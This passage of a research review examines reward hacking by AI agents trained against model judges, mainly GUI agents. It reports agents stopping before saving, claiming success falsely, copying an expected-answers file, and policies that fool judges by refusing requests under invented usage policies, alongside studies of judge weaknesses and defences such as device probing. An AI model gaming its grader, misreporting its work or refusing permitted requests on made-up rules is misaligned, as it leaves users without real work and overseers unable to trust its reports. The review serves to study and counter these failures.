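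The experiment also changed the conditions and the number of assessments together, although the two changes address different errors. Voting mainly reduces random error. If the assessments are independent, a failed episode that passes a single assessment 10% of the time wins a majority of five less than 1% of the time. But a screen that fools the judge 80% of the time wins a majority 94% of the time. Voting alone would make such cheats succeed more often, so any protection against them has to come from the stricter conditions.

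*WebGym* (2026) uses similar conditions for a web agent. GPT-4o first writes a list of criteria for each task, and the agent earns a reward only if the judge finds that it met all of them. On 80 episodes labelled by people, the criteria raised the precision of GPT-4o's verdicts, but it missed more real successes. The paper accepts this loss to make the reward more conservative. It describes the criteria as a precaution against answers that look right but that the evidence doesn't support, and does not report that the agent had learned to produce such answers.

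### A reward that can favour an unfinished task

The BlueLM-GUI reward raises a separate problem, which a better judge would not solve. The judge counts how many sub-goals the task needs, N, and how many the agent reached, d. If the episode took T steps, its reward is

R = 0.5 × d/N + 0.5 × N/T

The first term measures progress. The second is meant to discourage detours, but its numerator is the number of sub-goals the task needs, whether or not the agent reached them. Suppose the alarm task has four sub-goals: open a new alarm, set the time, choose the weekdays and save. An agent that completes all four in eight steps earns 0.5 × 4/4 + 0.5 × 4/8 = 0.75, while one that skips the weekdays and finishes in five steps earns 0.5 × 3/4 + 0.5 × 4/5 = 0.775.

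The unfinished alarm gets a higher reward even though the judge counted every sub-goal correctly. Using d instead of N in the second term would lower the unfinished alarm's reward to 0.675 and fix the problem in this example. The judge also rates individual steps, so a low rating for the premature stop could discourage it. The BlueLM-GUI developers don't report that their agent learned to skip sub-goals. If it had, the formula could have been the cause, but a developer who saw only shorter episodes and higher rewards might have blamed the judge.

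### A developer that found no substantial exploitation

ByteDance's *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025) describes training in which rewards rose and manual inspection found no substantial signs of reward hacking. The developers used GPT-4o to judge browsing tasks that involved finding information, and a reward model that writes out its verdicts to judge other web tasks. They suggest that model judges may work better for agents than for general text, because an agent's task has a more concrete end.

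Reinforcement learning also raised the agent's success on tests outside training, from 43.0% to 47.5% on OSWorld and from 64.6% to 73.3% on AndroidWorld. Programs rather than a model judge score both benchmarks, so the agent had gained real skill. But the report gives no verified pass rate for the training episodes, where the agent could still have fooled the judge on some tasks.

The inspection is hard to evaluate without knowing how many episodes people read, since a small sample can easily miss a rare cheat. The people reading may also miss an unsaved form for the same reason the judge does.

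The developers also tested UI-TARS-2 itself as a judge, on 300 episodes that people had labelled. It had an F1 score of 83.8 and a relatively high rate of false acceptances. For example, a judge that accepted 95% of successes with a precision of 75% would have about the same F1 score, and a quarter of the episodes it rewarded would be failures.

According to the report, such a judge can still train an agent because a failed episode often contains many correct steps, and rewarding those helps more than rewarding the wrong ones hurts. This is plausible for a genuine attempt that goes wrong at one point. The argument is weak for the unsaved alarm, where almost every step is correct and the one serious mistake is the decision to stop. Rewarding that episode teaches the agent to enter a time and choose weekdays, but also to stop before tapping Save.

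### Cheating outside training

Developers also catch cheating by agents that are not being trained with a judge. *Who Grades the Graders?* (Shi, Sharma et al., 2026) describes cases from Scale AI's collection of professional office tasks. In one case, an agent had to write two financial risk reports. It skipped the analysis, opened the file of expected answers with a text-extraction tool, and copied the contents word for word. The reports looked perfect and passed.

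The unconfirmed gain would not reveal this cheat if the judge and the checker both looked only at the finished reports, but the record of the agent's actions shows it opening the answer file. Shi and colleagues flag such episodes as cheating. They now recompute the results from the agent's submission for tasks that agents could pass by reproducing reference values, and use the reference only as a secondary check.

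The developers distinguish reward hacking they observed from weaknesses in the grading that no agent has exploited. In one test, a judge assessed a correct financial memo, but the software that prepared its input had left out the charts. The judge gave credit for the charts anyway, though it wrote that it could not verify their data. An agent trained with such a judge might learn that charts are optional, but nobody had trained an agent on these verdicts. After the developers added a vision model to process the charts, the grading caught another model's bar chart that showed a loss as a gain.

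Programs can miss errors too. Shi and colleagues took 38 deliverables, changed the most important number in each, and ran the programs meant to check them. No program failed its altered document. In 25 cases the score stayed perfect, and in the other 13 it fell by between 0.4% and 10.7%.

### Which cheats reach publication

Most of the detailed accounts describe text-based cheats, but these are the easiest to find and may not be the most common. Template code in a message to a user is easy to notice, and a developer can search thousands of responses for phrases that claim success. An unsaved form looks like a saved one until someone checks the device. An early stop can look like efficiency, since agents can also need fewer steps as they improve, as both UI-TARS-2 and the agent of Yang and colleagues did.

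Published accounts also come mostly from projects that succeeded. Froger and colleagues describe their exploit and the check that stopped it in an appendix to a benchmark paper. Yang and colleagues compare their failed judge with two that worked. A developer whose run collapses for a similar reason may change the judge, start again and publish only the second run. First-hand accounts can show that a behaviour occurs, but not how often, because outsiders don't know how many runs failed or how many developers looked for cheating and found none.

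## Experiments on when a policy finds a judge's weakness

To find out why a policy exploits one judge and not another, researchers need many training runs that differ in only one respect. With GUI agents, this takes a lot of time and compute because every episode involves many steps on a live device or browser. Most such experiments therefore use text or image tasks, where the policy gives a single answer. Lyu and colleagues used about 242 GPU hours for the 46 runs in their study of loopholes. Each main run scored 76,800 answers, more than the roughly 54,000 episodes Yang and colleagues used for web-agent training.

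### Predicting which cheat a policy learns

Lyu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, on maths problems with whole-number answers. A judge compared each answer with the reference answer, and its verdict was the only reward. A hidden program also checked the answers, but its results were not used in training. The researchers tracked 14 kinds of cheating answer that fool some judges of this type, such as a lone "{", the words "Thought process:" with nothing after them, or a bare claim that the answer is correct.

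Before training, they measured how often the starting policy produces each cheat (its propensity, p) and how often the judge accepts it (c in the earlier calculation). With 256 answers per training step, the expected number of rewarded cheats per step is

exposure = 256 × p × c

In one run, the policy falsely claimed authority for its answer 2.1% of the time, and the judge accepted 61% of these claims, giving an exposure of 3.3. The policy justified its answer with an empty explanation only 0.6% of the time, and the judge accepted 90% of these, giving an exposure of about 1.4. The false claim of authority spread first, although the judge accepted a higher share of the empty explanations.

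The policy rarely cheated on its own, so the researchers first fine-tuned it on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of them with examples of each cheat. This changed how likely the policy was to cheat without changing the judge. They then ran 300 steps of GRPO, and counted a cheat as learned once wrong answers of that kind that the judge accepted had risen by at least five percentage points in two consecutive tests.

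The policy learned a cheat in 12 of the 36 main runs. The table shows how often each measure gave its highest score to the cheat the policy learned first. The last column, which covers 24 of the runs, shows the chance that the measure ranks a learned cheat above one the policy did not learn. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Measure before training | First cheat identified | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|
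| Exposure | 12 of 12 | 0.974 |
| Judge's acceptance of the cheat (c) | 6 of 12 | 0.937 |
| Policy's propensity (p) | 2 of 12 | 0.847 |
| Judge's accuracy on ordinary answers | – | 0.379 |

Accuracy on ordinary answers was worse than guessing at predicting which judges the policy would exploit. One judge classified 97.9% of the policy's ordinary answers correctly, but the policy exploited it in all three runs on hard problems. The policy exploited a related judge with 93.3% accuracy in only one of three runs. The more accurate judge accepted a lone "{" as an answer on 63% of problems, and the less accurate one did so on 13%.

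Doubling exposure also roughly halved the number of steps before a cheat took hold. By then, the winning cheats had received between 234 and 804 rewards. In six later runs with two planted cheats, which made up 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning examples, the researchers correctly predicted which cheat would appear first and in what range of steps.

The prediction covers only the first cheat to take hold. In three of those six runs, the other planted cheat later replaced it, and the judge accepted the replacement more often. When the researchers repeated two runs and automatically rejected the first cheat, a different one still took hold, only 10 steps later than the first had in one run and 20 in the other.

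The reasoning behind exposure should also apply to GUI agents, because GRPO can only reinforce a cheat that the policy tries and the judge accepts. Suppose a starting agent leaves 4% of its alarms unsaved and the judge accepts half of those. With 64 episodes per step, as in the OSWorld runs of Wan and colleagues, training would produce about 1.3 rewarded cheats per step, or 96 over 75 steps. It is unknown whether 96 would be enough, because the thresholds from the maths runs depend on the learning rate and on answers of a few words, while a GUI cheat can involve a long series of actions. Counting unsaved alarms is also harder than searching answers for a lone "{".

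### An exploitable judge that the policy never exploited

Lyu and colleagues also trained the policy without planted cheats against the judge that accepted "{" on 63% of problems. The policy produced 5 cheating answers in 76,800, and no cheat took hold. No cheat took hold in three more such runs against the most vulnerable of the main judges either, but one did in all three matching runs with planted cheats. In a larger sample, the original policy had cheated in 19 of 174,760 answers. At that rate, even a judge that accepted every cheat would reward only about eight in 300 steps.

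A training run without cheating therefore does not prove that a judge is robust, because the same judge might fail with a policy that starts with different behavior.

Cheats can also be plausible wrong answers, not just oddities like a lone "{". Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, planted no weakness in the judges, yet they accepted more and more wrong answers as training went on. The policies, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, solved school maths problems. The judge saw the problem and the worked solution but, like most GUI judges, no reference answer. In one example, the policy correctly found that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but gave the total as 31 instead of 41, and the judge accepted it. The starting policies got 39% to 67% of the test problems wrong, so training had many plausible mistakes to reinforce.

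Early stops and unsaved forms are more like these plausible mistakes than like a lone "{". The Qwen-UI-Agent developers list premature completion among their agent's recurring errors, so some GUI agents stop too early even before a judge rewards it. Stranger cheats, such as the template code that fooled the Gaia2 judge, may start out much rarer.

Imitation training could also make a cheat more common. In the main comparison by Lyu and colleagues, the policy never learned a cheat planted at 0.3%. It learned 2 of 112 cheats planted at 1.2% and 7 of 112 planted at 4%, though this trend narrowly missed statistical significance. If a GUI agent learns to leave forms unsaved by imitating episodes that a lenient judge accepted, the same judge could later reward the habit.

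### Hard tasks

To test the effect of difficulty, Lyu and colleagues trained separately on hard problems, which the policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts, and easy ones, which it had solved five to seven times. In 7 of 12 matched pairs of runs, the policy adopted a cheat on the hard problems but not the easy ones, and the reverse never happened. The judges accepted 14.7% of cheats in each set.

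The difference came from how often the judges accepted the other answers in each group. On hard problems, the vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of all answers early in training, so an accepted answer received an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0. On easy problems they accepted almost two-thirds, and the advantage was only 0.7 to 0.8. Ordinary answers to easy problems also passed so often that many cheats could not do better.

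One of the few failed predictions illustrates that last point. Exposure ranked a cheat that imitates a system message highly, but the cheat never spread. The judge accepted it only 30% of the time, compared with 26% for the policy's answers in general, which fits the earlier condition that a cheat must pass more often than an honest try. Subtracting the general pass rate from c before multiplying by the propensity, and scaling for the spread of rewards, raised the ranking score from 0.974 to 0.993.

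Of these conditions, difficulty seems the most likely to carry over to GUI agents, because many GUI projects use the same advantage formula. In the maths experiment, however, the hard and easy problems came partly from different collections, so something other than difficulty may have contributed to the result.

### Weak and strong judges

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* varies only the judge. Its policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, answers medical or science questions, and the judge marks each answer against a list of criteria. GPT-4o-mini is the weak judge and GPT-OSS-120B is the strong one. A reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 marks the same answers but has no effect on the reward. According to the panel's majority vote, before training the weak judge wrongly credited about 10% of the medical criteria and 20% of the science criteria, while the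 strong judge wrongly credited about 5% of each.

As training went on, the weak judge was wrong about a growing share of the medical criteria it newly credited. The share that all three panel members rejected reached 65% in medicine and rose from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science.

The policy trained with the weak judge reached its best real quality well before training ended. Its score on HealthBench, a separate set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, reached 29.3% at step 200 and fell to 27.7% by step 450, erasing a quarter of its gain. The weak judge's reward kept rising, so the reward did not show this decline. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 31.9% at step 350 and stayed close to that. Each setting had only one training run, so the step at which quality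 peaks could easily change in a repeat.

During training, the policy caused the judge to make more mistakes, but the kinds of mistake hardly changed. About 36% of the wrongly credited criteria had several parts, of which the answer met only some. Another 35% required something the answer never stated, and the rest involved related but different content. If GUI judges behave the same way, developers could learn a lot by reading false acceptances from early in a run. Partly finished tasks are already a common source of error for GUI judges.

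A strong judge can also reward worse answers when it correctly applies an incomplete list of criteria. After a policy was trained with the strong medical judge, the panel preferred its answers on 85.8% of questions when using the criteria, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% without them. The trained policy's answers were more complete but also longer and less accurate. A GUI judge with a list of conditions could have the same problem, for example if no condition requires the agent to leave the user's other alarms alone.

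In Wang's maths runs, the judge affected how quickly and how much the policy cheated. The table covers the smaller policy, which was 33% accurate before training, with three judges from the same model family. "Onset" is the step at which the judge's rate of accepting wrong answers had risen 30% of the way from its starting value to 100%.

| Size of judge | Wrong answers accepted at start | Wrong answers accepted in steps 101–150 | Onset | Policy's accuracy at step 150 |
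|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 45% | 99% | step 14 | 9% |
| 3B | 27% | 86% | step 17 | 25% |
| 7B | 16% | 47% | step 49 | 33% |

Training against the 7B judge did not make the policy less accurate, but the share of wrong answers the judge accepted still tripled. The flat accuracy is weak evidence about this judge, because rewarding only correct answers did not detectably improve the smaller policy either. Size is a poor way to compare judges from different families. An 8B Llama judge ended up accepting 76% of wrong answers, and a 7B OLMo judge accepted 89%.

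The advantage of a stronger judge should extend to GUI agents, and the comparisons of GUI judges suggest the same. But a policy trained with a judge that looks strong may simply learn a better way to cheat. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained policies for up to 1,200 steps with judges that reason before scoring. The policies also scored well with gpt-oss-120b, a stronger model used as the reference.

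The trained models fooled the training judge by refusing the user's request, inventing a usage policy that forbade it, and declaring the refusal appropriate. The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which preferred one such model's responses to Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90% of the time in a creative writing test. A reference judge can therefore miss the same cheat as the training judge, and this was also a risk in the web-agent runs that GPT-4.1 scored.

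### Why larger policies still cheat

*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea that a more capable policy has less need to cheat, using vision-language models of 2 to 32 billion parameters. Each model received an image and a question, and had to answer harmless requests and refuse risky ones. The rewards in this experiment came from fixed rules, not a judge. After training, Qwen3-VL-235B identified answers that looked like reward hacking, such as needless refusals and generic replies.

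The researchers compared three rewards. The simplest depended mainly on whether the model answered or refused. The second also gave credit for words that matched a reference answer. The most detailed added credit for naming things in the image and a penalty for unsupported words. The table shows the share of answers that the larger model classified as hacking.

| Policy size | Answer or refuse | With reference answer | With image keywords |
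|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 42.6% | 25.5% | 27.7% |
| 4B | 33.2% | 16.6% | 20.0% |
| 8B | 19.1% | 14.5% | 17.2% |
| 32B | 18.3% | 11.9% | 14.1% |

Larger models hacked less, but with the simplest reward there was almost no improvement from 8B to 32B. That reward also made the 32B model worse than its starting version on 54.9% of the test questions.

The reward rules may explain this. The model gained 3 points for refusing a risky request and lost 3 for answering it. It gained 1.5 points for answering a harmless request and lost 1.5 for refusing it. About 36% of the training requests were risky, so a model that could not tell the two kinds apart would average +0.12 points per request by refusing everything and −0.12 by answering everything. A larger model can recognise more of the harmless requests, which gives it less reason to refuse them. But the simplest reward did not depend on whether an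 answer was correct, and it deducted 0.01 points per word, so even a larger model would earn half a point more for a vague 10-word answer than for a helpful 60-word one.

The hacking rates include any bad behavior that the models already showed before reinforcement learning. To account for this, Yao and colleagues look only at answers that earned more reward than the starting model's. In several settings, hacking was more common among these answers than overall, which suggests that training was reinforcing it.

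Credit for image keywords increased hacking at every size, by 2.2 to 3.4 points. Any one of these differences could be chance in a test of 320 questions, but all four are in the same direction. On questions about charts, the researchers replaced the keyword check with a vision-language judge, and hacking fell from 10.0% to 8.5%. They conclude that extra visual evidence helps only if the reward checks it reliably. This is plausible, but the change of task could also explain the drop.

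The rubric study also trained larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, against the weak medical judge. Wrongly credited criteria grew by about 25 points, as they had with the 7B model. The larger policies did give better answers by the panel's standard, so size can evidently improve real skill without making the judge's mistakes less rewarding.

A larger GUI agent should finish more tasks honestly, which reduces the benefit of cheating. But it may also be better at producing a final screen or closing message that convinces the judge. Finding out which effect is larger would require measuring J and G for agents of several sizes.

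### How long a cheat takes to appear

Some cheats appear only after hundreds of training steps. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave a judge known biases by adding a bonus for features such as certain words or self-praise. Hacking began in six of their eight settings, between steps 68 and 478. Hacking through self-praise began last, at steps 460 and 478, so a developer who stopped training at step 400 would have seen no sign of it.

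Hacking never appeared in the two remaining settings. The researchers suspect that the rewarded feature was too rare for the policy to find, which would match the unplanted runs of Lyu and colleagues.

Cheats tended to appear sooner when the rewarded feature was already common in good answers. Training then reinforces the feature along with the real skill, before the bonus has much effect. False closing messages and unsaved alarms both share features with honest successes, so they may emerge early. Wan and colleagues measured a large unconfirmed gain with CUAJudge within 75 steps, so such gains do not always require long training.

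Step counts from different experiments are not comparable, because Lyu and colleagues used 256 answers per step, Wang used 64, and their learning rates also differed. The number of rewarded cheats is a more useful measure of when a policy finds a judge's weakness.

The change can be sudden. In *When Does a Video-Language Model Stop Watching?*, Xu (2026) trained a model to answer questions about videos and tested whether its answers changed when the frames were in random order. The share of answers that stayed the same rose from about 77% to 91%, mostly between steps 16 and 24, and a second run closely matched the first. Penalising such answers for 50 steps brought the share down to 60% if the penalty began before the jump, but the share remained between 78% and 88% if it began afterwards.

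The reward here came from matching answers, not from a judge, and some questions may not depend on the order of frames. Still, the sudden rise suggests that GUI developers who compare J with G only occasionally may notice a gap only after the behavior has become harder to remove.

### Penalties for drifting from the starting policy

Many training methods penalise the policy for moving away from its starting behaviour. They subtract β × D from the reward, where β is a chosen weight and D, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved. Neither Lyu and colleagues nor Wang used this penalty, and its absence may have made cheating easier to learn.

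*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives the best evidence that the penalty helps. A 1.5-billion-parameter policy trained on school maths with a model judge started at 37.5% accuracy, then fell to 1.9% without the penalty and rose to 55.5% with it. The penalty made much less difference to a 0.5-billion-parameter policy, which reached 20.7% without it and 24.2% with it. The paper's own method, which discourages solutions where a small change to the model would greatly change the reward, did better for both policies, reaching 67.8% for the larger and 41.0% for the smaller.

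The penalty did not prevent hacking in other experiments, including the rubric study, which used a weight of 0.01, and Yao and colleagues' study, which used 0.04. Liu and colleagues left the penalty out of their main runs because they had not seen it improve results.

A small penalty weight may not be enough to discourage cheating. Suppose the policy chooses only between honest tries, which pass 26% of the time, and cheats, which pass 50% of the time. If cheats grow from 1% to 50% of episodes, the average reward rises by 0.12 and D is 1.61. With a weight of 0.04, the penalty is about 0.06, which is less than the reward gained. If cheats start at 20% of episodes instead, D is 0.22 and the penalty is below 0.01. The penalty is therefore weakest against the cheats that the policy already uses most.

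The penalty can also hold back useful learning. In one setting described in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), training without the penalty was already reducing the share of cheats among accepted answers. A strong penalty stopped that improvement, and accuracy fell from 97.8% to 82.1%. The paper argues that the penalty helps only when the starting policy has a better mix of accepted answers than training without it would produce. The penalty could therefore offer little protection for a GUI agent that already stops early.

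### Which conditions have been tested on GUI agents

| Condition | Evidence from text and image tasks | Test on GUI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Weak or lenient judge | Consistent: weaker judges led to more cheating in the rubric and school maths runs | Partial: researchers have compared judges on the same agent |
| Cheat already present in the starting policy | Strong for planted cheats | None known |
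| Hard tasks | Strong in one maths study | None known |
| Long training | Some cheats appeared after step 450, others before step 20 | None known that varies length and reports J and G |
| No penalty for drifting | Mixed | None known |
| Small policy | Mixed: larger policies cheated less in one study but not in another | None known that reports J and G by size |

The comparisons of GUI judges do not isolate the effect of leniency, because CUAJudge, SeekJudge and OS-Themis differ in design as well as leniency. Hu and colleagues describe keeping judges robust under sustained training as an open challenge.

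Some of these tests would need no more training. A developer who has both verdicts for a run could group the tasks by the agent's starting success rate and calculate the unconfirmed gain for each group. If the maths results carry over, the gain should be largest on tasks that the agent could rarely do at the start. The developer could also use the same records to check whether the cheats that spread were those with the highest exposure, if someone had counted the cheats in the first episodes.

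## Trials of judges that are harder to fool

Researchers have tried to reduce false acceptances by hiding the agent's text from the judge, taking several votes, checking an episode piece by piece, training judges on convincing failures, and inspecting the device after the agent stops. Only inspection gives the judge evidence that isn't in the recording. The other methods change how the judge uses the recording, and most of them also make it reject more real successes.

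### Judging from screenshots alone

*ZeroGUI* (Yang, Su and colleagues, 2025) gave its judge the task and every screenshot, but hid the agent's text so that false claims of success could not affect the verdict. The judge, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, assessed each episode four times, and the agent earned a reward only if it passed all four times. The judge's prompt includes a worked example in which an episode fails because no screenshot shows the agent saving some emails. The episode with the unsaved alarm should fail for the same reason if the judge follows the example.

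To test these choices, the researchers labelled a sample of episodes by hand and trained a separate agent with each version of the judge. The last column shows the agents' success on OSWorld tasks in Chrome, the email program Thunderbird and the media player VLC.

| What the judge uses | Precision | Successes accepted | Agent's success after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| All screenshots and the agent's text | 44.3% | 74.5% | 24.0% |
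| All screenshots | 53.7% | 61.7% | 25.6% |
| All screenshots, unanimous vote of four | 61.5% | 51.1% | 27.2% |

The percentages are consistent with a sample containing only 47 real successes. If that is right, the judge accepted 35 successes and 44 failures when it saw the agent's text, and 29 successes and 25 failures when it didn't. Agents trained with more precise judges scored higher, even though the most precise judge accepted the fewest successes. But the differences between agents are small, and the paper gives no spread for this comparison. Repeated evaluations on the full OSWorld set varied by about one point.

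*OSReward* found that removing the agent's reasoning and actions lowered judges' accuracy by 7.2 points, which seems to conflict with these results. But a judge can be more accurate on ordinary episodes and still be easier to fool once an agent learns to make claims. Suppose that on recorded episodes, a judge that reads the agent's text is wrong about 10% of successes and 10% of failures, while a judge that sees only screenshots is wrong about 17% of each. Now suppose training teaches the agent to claim success every time, and this raises the first judge's acceptance of failures by 27 points, as invented progress did for GPT-4o. If 20% of attempts succeed, the first judge's accuracy falls to 68%, while the second judge's stays at 83%.

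The value of an agent's text to a judge also depends on which agent wrote it. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared a ZeroGUI-style judge with a version that also received the agent's actions and text. Judged against human verdicts, the additions raised accuracy from 83.7% to 84.7% on desktop episodes from Claude Sonnet 4.5, but lowered it from 86.7% to 85.3% on those from the much weaker UI-TARS-1.5-7B. These differences amount to only a few episodes out of 361, though results on phone tasks show the same pattern. The researchers attribute the drop to false statements in the weaker agent's reasoning.

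As a compromise, their own judge, VAGEN, uses another model's summary of each step, which keeps what the agent did and saw but omits its plans. The summary still relies partly on the agent's account of the screen, so a policy might learn to present a false claim as an observation ("the alarm now appears in the list").

Hiding the text doesn't stop an agent from fooling the judge with a convincing screen, and a warning sign in the ZeroGUI results is that training apparently made the agent worse at handling impossible tasks. Thirty of OSWorld's 369 tasks are impossible, and the agent should say so. Training raised UI-TARS's success from 17.7% to 20.2% on all tasks and from 11.3% to 15.8% on the possible ones. These figures imply that the agent handled about 90% of the impossible tasks correctly before training and about 70% afterwards. Yang and colleagues suggest that false acceptances may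 have made the agent overconfident, or that the judge knew too little about the software to recognise an impossible task.

### Why more votes help so little

Most of the judge's 25 false acceptances in the ZeroGUI sample were probably consistent errors, since about 15 survived a unanimous vote of four. Almost none should have survived if the errors had been random.

A policy can exploit such consistent errors even when the vote must be unanimous. Suppose a judge passes a finished alarm 95% of the time, the unsaved editing screen 80% of the time, and other failures 10% of the time. If its verdicts on the same episode are independent, a unanimous vote of four passes the finished alarm 81% of the time, the unsaved screen 41% of the time, and other failures almost never. An agent whose honest attempts succeed 20% of the time would then pass 16% of the time by trying and 41% of the time by stopping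 at the unsaved screen. The vote lowers these rates from 27% and 80%, but cheating still passes more than twice as often.

Having different models vote helps little, because they tend to make the same mistakes. In *OSReward*, a majority vote of the top three judges beat the best single judge by only about one point, at several times the cost. At least one judge in the pool was right for 99% of episodes, but a vote can't identify which one. Making judges reason for longer improved the weakest model tested by a few points and the strongest ones by almost nothing.

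### Checking an episode in parts

OS-Themis divides the judging among four agents. For the weekday alarm, a selector might pick three milestones: the time reads 7:30, the five weekdays are selected, and the alarm is saved. A verifier then compares the screenshots before and after each step. A reviewer looks for gaps, such as a missing check that the change was saved, and can send the milestones back for revision. A judge then weighs the whole exchange and gives the verdict.

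Li and colleagues removed or changed one part at a time and tested each version on the recorded episodes of OmniGUIRewardBench.

| Version of OS-Themis | Precision | Successes accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 92.8% | 82.3% |
| No reviewer | 85.7% | 88.4% |
| No verifier (milestones assumed complete) | 77.2% | 90.1% |
| No judge agent (every milestone must pass) | 89.7% | 5.0% |

The reviewer cut false acceptances from about 103 to 45, but also cut correct acceptances from about 619 to 576. The researchers also tried a reviewer that gave constructive advice instead of searching for faults. It balanced the two kinds of error more evenly, but they chose the stricter reviewer because false acceptances reinforce wrong behaviour.

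The last row of the table shows that strict rules can fail badly. An agent might select Sunday by mistake, correct it and save the right alarm. If one milestone covers the mistaken tap, the episode fails even though the user got what they wanted. A rule that requires every condition to hold, like BlueLM-GUI's, therefore works best when the conditions describe the result rather than every step.

A policy could still exploit OS-Themis if the judge's agents share a blind spot. The selector and verifier also read the policy's text, so false claims in it could influence which milestones they choose and how they assess them. Li and colleagues warn of "semantic reward hacking", in which a policy finds screens that exploit gaps in the models' reasoning. They add that several agents built on general-purpose models may reinforce the same bias.

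Their comparisons with ZeroGUI use a version whose judge receives only the last two screenshots, whereas the original judge receives all of them. The small gains from ZeroGUI in their phone experiments may therefore be weak evidence of how well the original design works.

SeekJudge uses separate agents to find evidence and to read it. One agent describes how the screen changed at each step, and another works out which button or field each click hit. Their descriptions form a text timeline. A third agent, Seek, reads the timeline and asks focused questions, such as whether Friday is selected in the seventh screenshot. A fourth agent answers each question by looking only at the screenshot in question. Seek can ask questions for up to eight rounds before it scores the episode.

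In the example of the unsaved alarm, the timeline would contain no tap on Save, whatever the agent wrote. The design also avoids presenting the decisive screenshot among many others, which had made another judge less accurate. For an episode with 52 images, SeekJudge's largest single input is about 12,000 tokens, compared with 48,000 for OS-Themis and 80,000 for CUAJudge.

Wan and colleagues tested the design with a pair of strong models on 278 hard episodes. Adding the rounds of questions raised the F1 score from 72.6 to 74.9, less than the 5.5 points gained from the descriptions of screen changes. The design alone doesn't make a judge strict. The untrained Qwen3-VL-8B, used as the judge in this design, accepted 96.4% of successes, but only 56.6% of the episodes it accepted were real successes. SeekJudge-9B, which the researchers trained on the outputs of larger models, accepted 80.8% of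 successes, and 68.6% of the episodes it accepted were real successes. It is built on a newer base model, so training may not explain the whole difference.

SeekJudge also has weak points that a policy could find. Seek doesn't view screenshots directly, so a mistaken description in the timeline may keep it from asking the right question. A tap on Save that had no effect could also look like a finished task if the next screen is ambiguous. In training, SeekJudge's unconfirmed gain was much smaller than CUAJudge's, but it was not zero.

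### Training a judge on convincing failures

*OSReward* used its findings to train a judge, OS-Shepherd, in two sizes. Training required far more labelled episodes than people could provide, so the paper collected about 320,000 verdicts from strong model judges. It kept an episode only if the judges were nearly unanimous and the strongest ones did not dissent, which retained about 85% of the episodes. It also deliberately collected many real failures. The final set has about 96,600 examples, each with a judge's written reasoning and verdict.

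The researchers first trained a Qwen3.5 model to imitate the reasoning and verdicts. They then looked for false successes that the model judged correctly on only some attempts, and used reinforcement learning to make the correct verdicts more likely. The table compares the trained judges with the models they started from.

| Judge | Successes accepted | Failures accepted | Hard successes accepted | Hard failures accepted |
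|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 98.9% | 40.1% | 97.7% | 85.9% |
| OS-Shepherd-9B | 86.6% | 14.0% | 66.3% | 42.4% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 92.4% | 25.5% | 83.7% | 63.1% |
| OS-Shepherd-35B | 85.0% | 13.8% | 68.6% | 39.9% |

The smaller judge became much stricter and also better at telling success from failure. The gap between its two acceptance rates, D, rose from 0.59 to 0.73 on the full set and from 0.12 to 0.24 on the hard set. On three other benchmarks, though, the researchers report that training mainly made the judge catch more failures and recognise fewer successes, leaving its average accuracy across the two roughly unchanged. When Wan and colleagues independently tested OS-Shepherd-9B on their 278 episodes, it had a precision of 74.2% and accepted 63.4% of successes.

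OS-Shepherd-9B is cheap enough to use in training. The researchers estimate that 51,200 verdicts would cost about $68 with it and about $4,000 with Claude Opus 4.8.

OS-Shepherd may also learn mistakes from its training data. Requiring the judges to agree removes episodes on which they differ, but a false success that fools all of them stays in the data, labeled as a success. This could happen repeatedly, because judges often err on the same episodes. A policy trained against OS-Shepherd could also learn kinds of false success that are rare in the data. Even without such learning, the smaller judge accepts 42% of the hard failures.

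### Inspecting the device after the episode

A judge that can operate the device can look up whether the alarm exists. Suppose the agent stops on the unsaved editing screen. The judge turns the user's request into a check that the clock app lists an alarm for 7:30 that repeats from Monday to Friday. A second agent, the probe, leaves the editing screen, opens the list and finds no such alarm, so the judge fails the episode. The same check catches the other two cheats. If the agent had stopped before setting the repeat, the probe would find a one-off alarm, and if it had only claimed success, the probe would find no alarm.

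The probe can also change the state it is meant to check. Some apps save changes automatically when the user leaves a screen, and others ask whether to save them. If the agent leaves an alarm unsaved and the probe triggers the save, the probe completes the task itself and then finds the alarm in place. A policy could learn to stop on such screens and leave the last step to the probe.

*PRORE* (Dai, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes an early version of this idea for phones. A general model writes a probing task, and an agent trained to use phones carries it out. The general model then compares what the probe found with a summary of the original episode. In one example, the original agent moved a note to another folder, but a similarly named file on the final screen misled an ordinary judge into marking the episode as a failure. The probe opened the destination folder and found the note.

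Probing is usually easier than doing the original task. On AndroidWorld, the same agent completed 66.7% of probing tasks in an average of 6.2 steps, and 53.6% of the original tasks in an average of 14.7 steps. The third of probes that failed can still lead the judge to reject real successes. In one test, adding probes based on a simple instruction reduced false acceptances from 7.7% to 2.6% of episodes, but raised wrongful rejections from 3.4% to 7.9%. The complete system, which plans probes better and repeats them, brought each error rate down to 2.6%. Judging by the percentages, this test probably covered fewer than 120 episodes.

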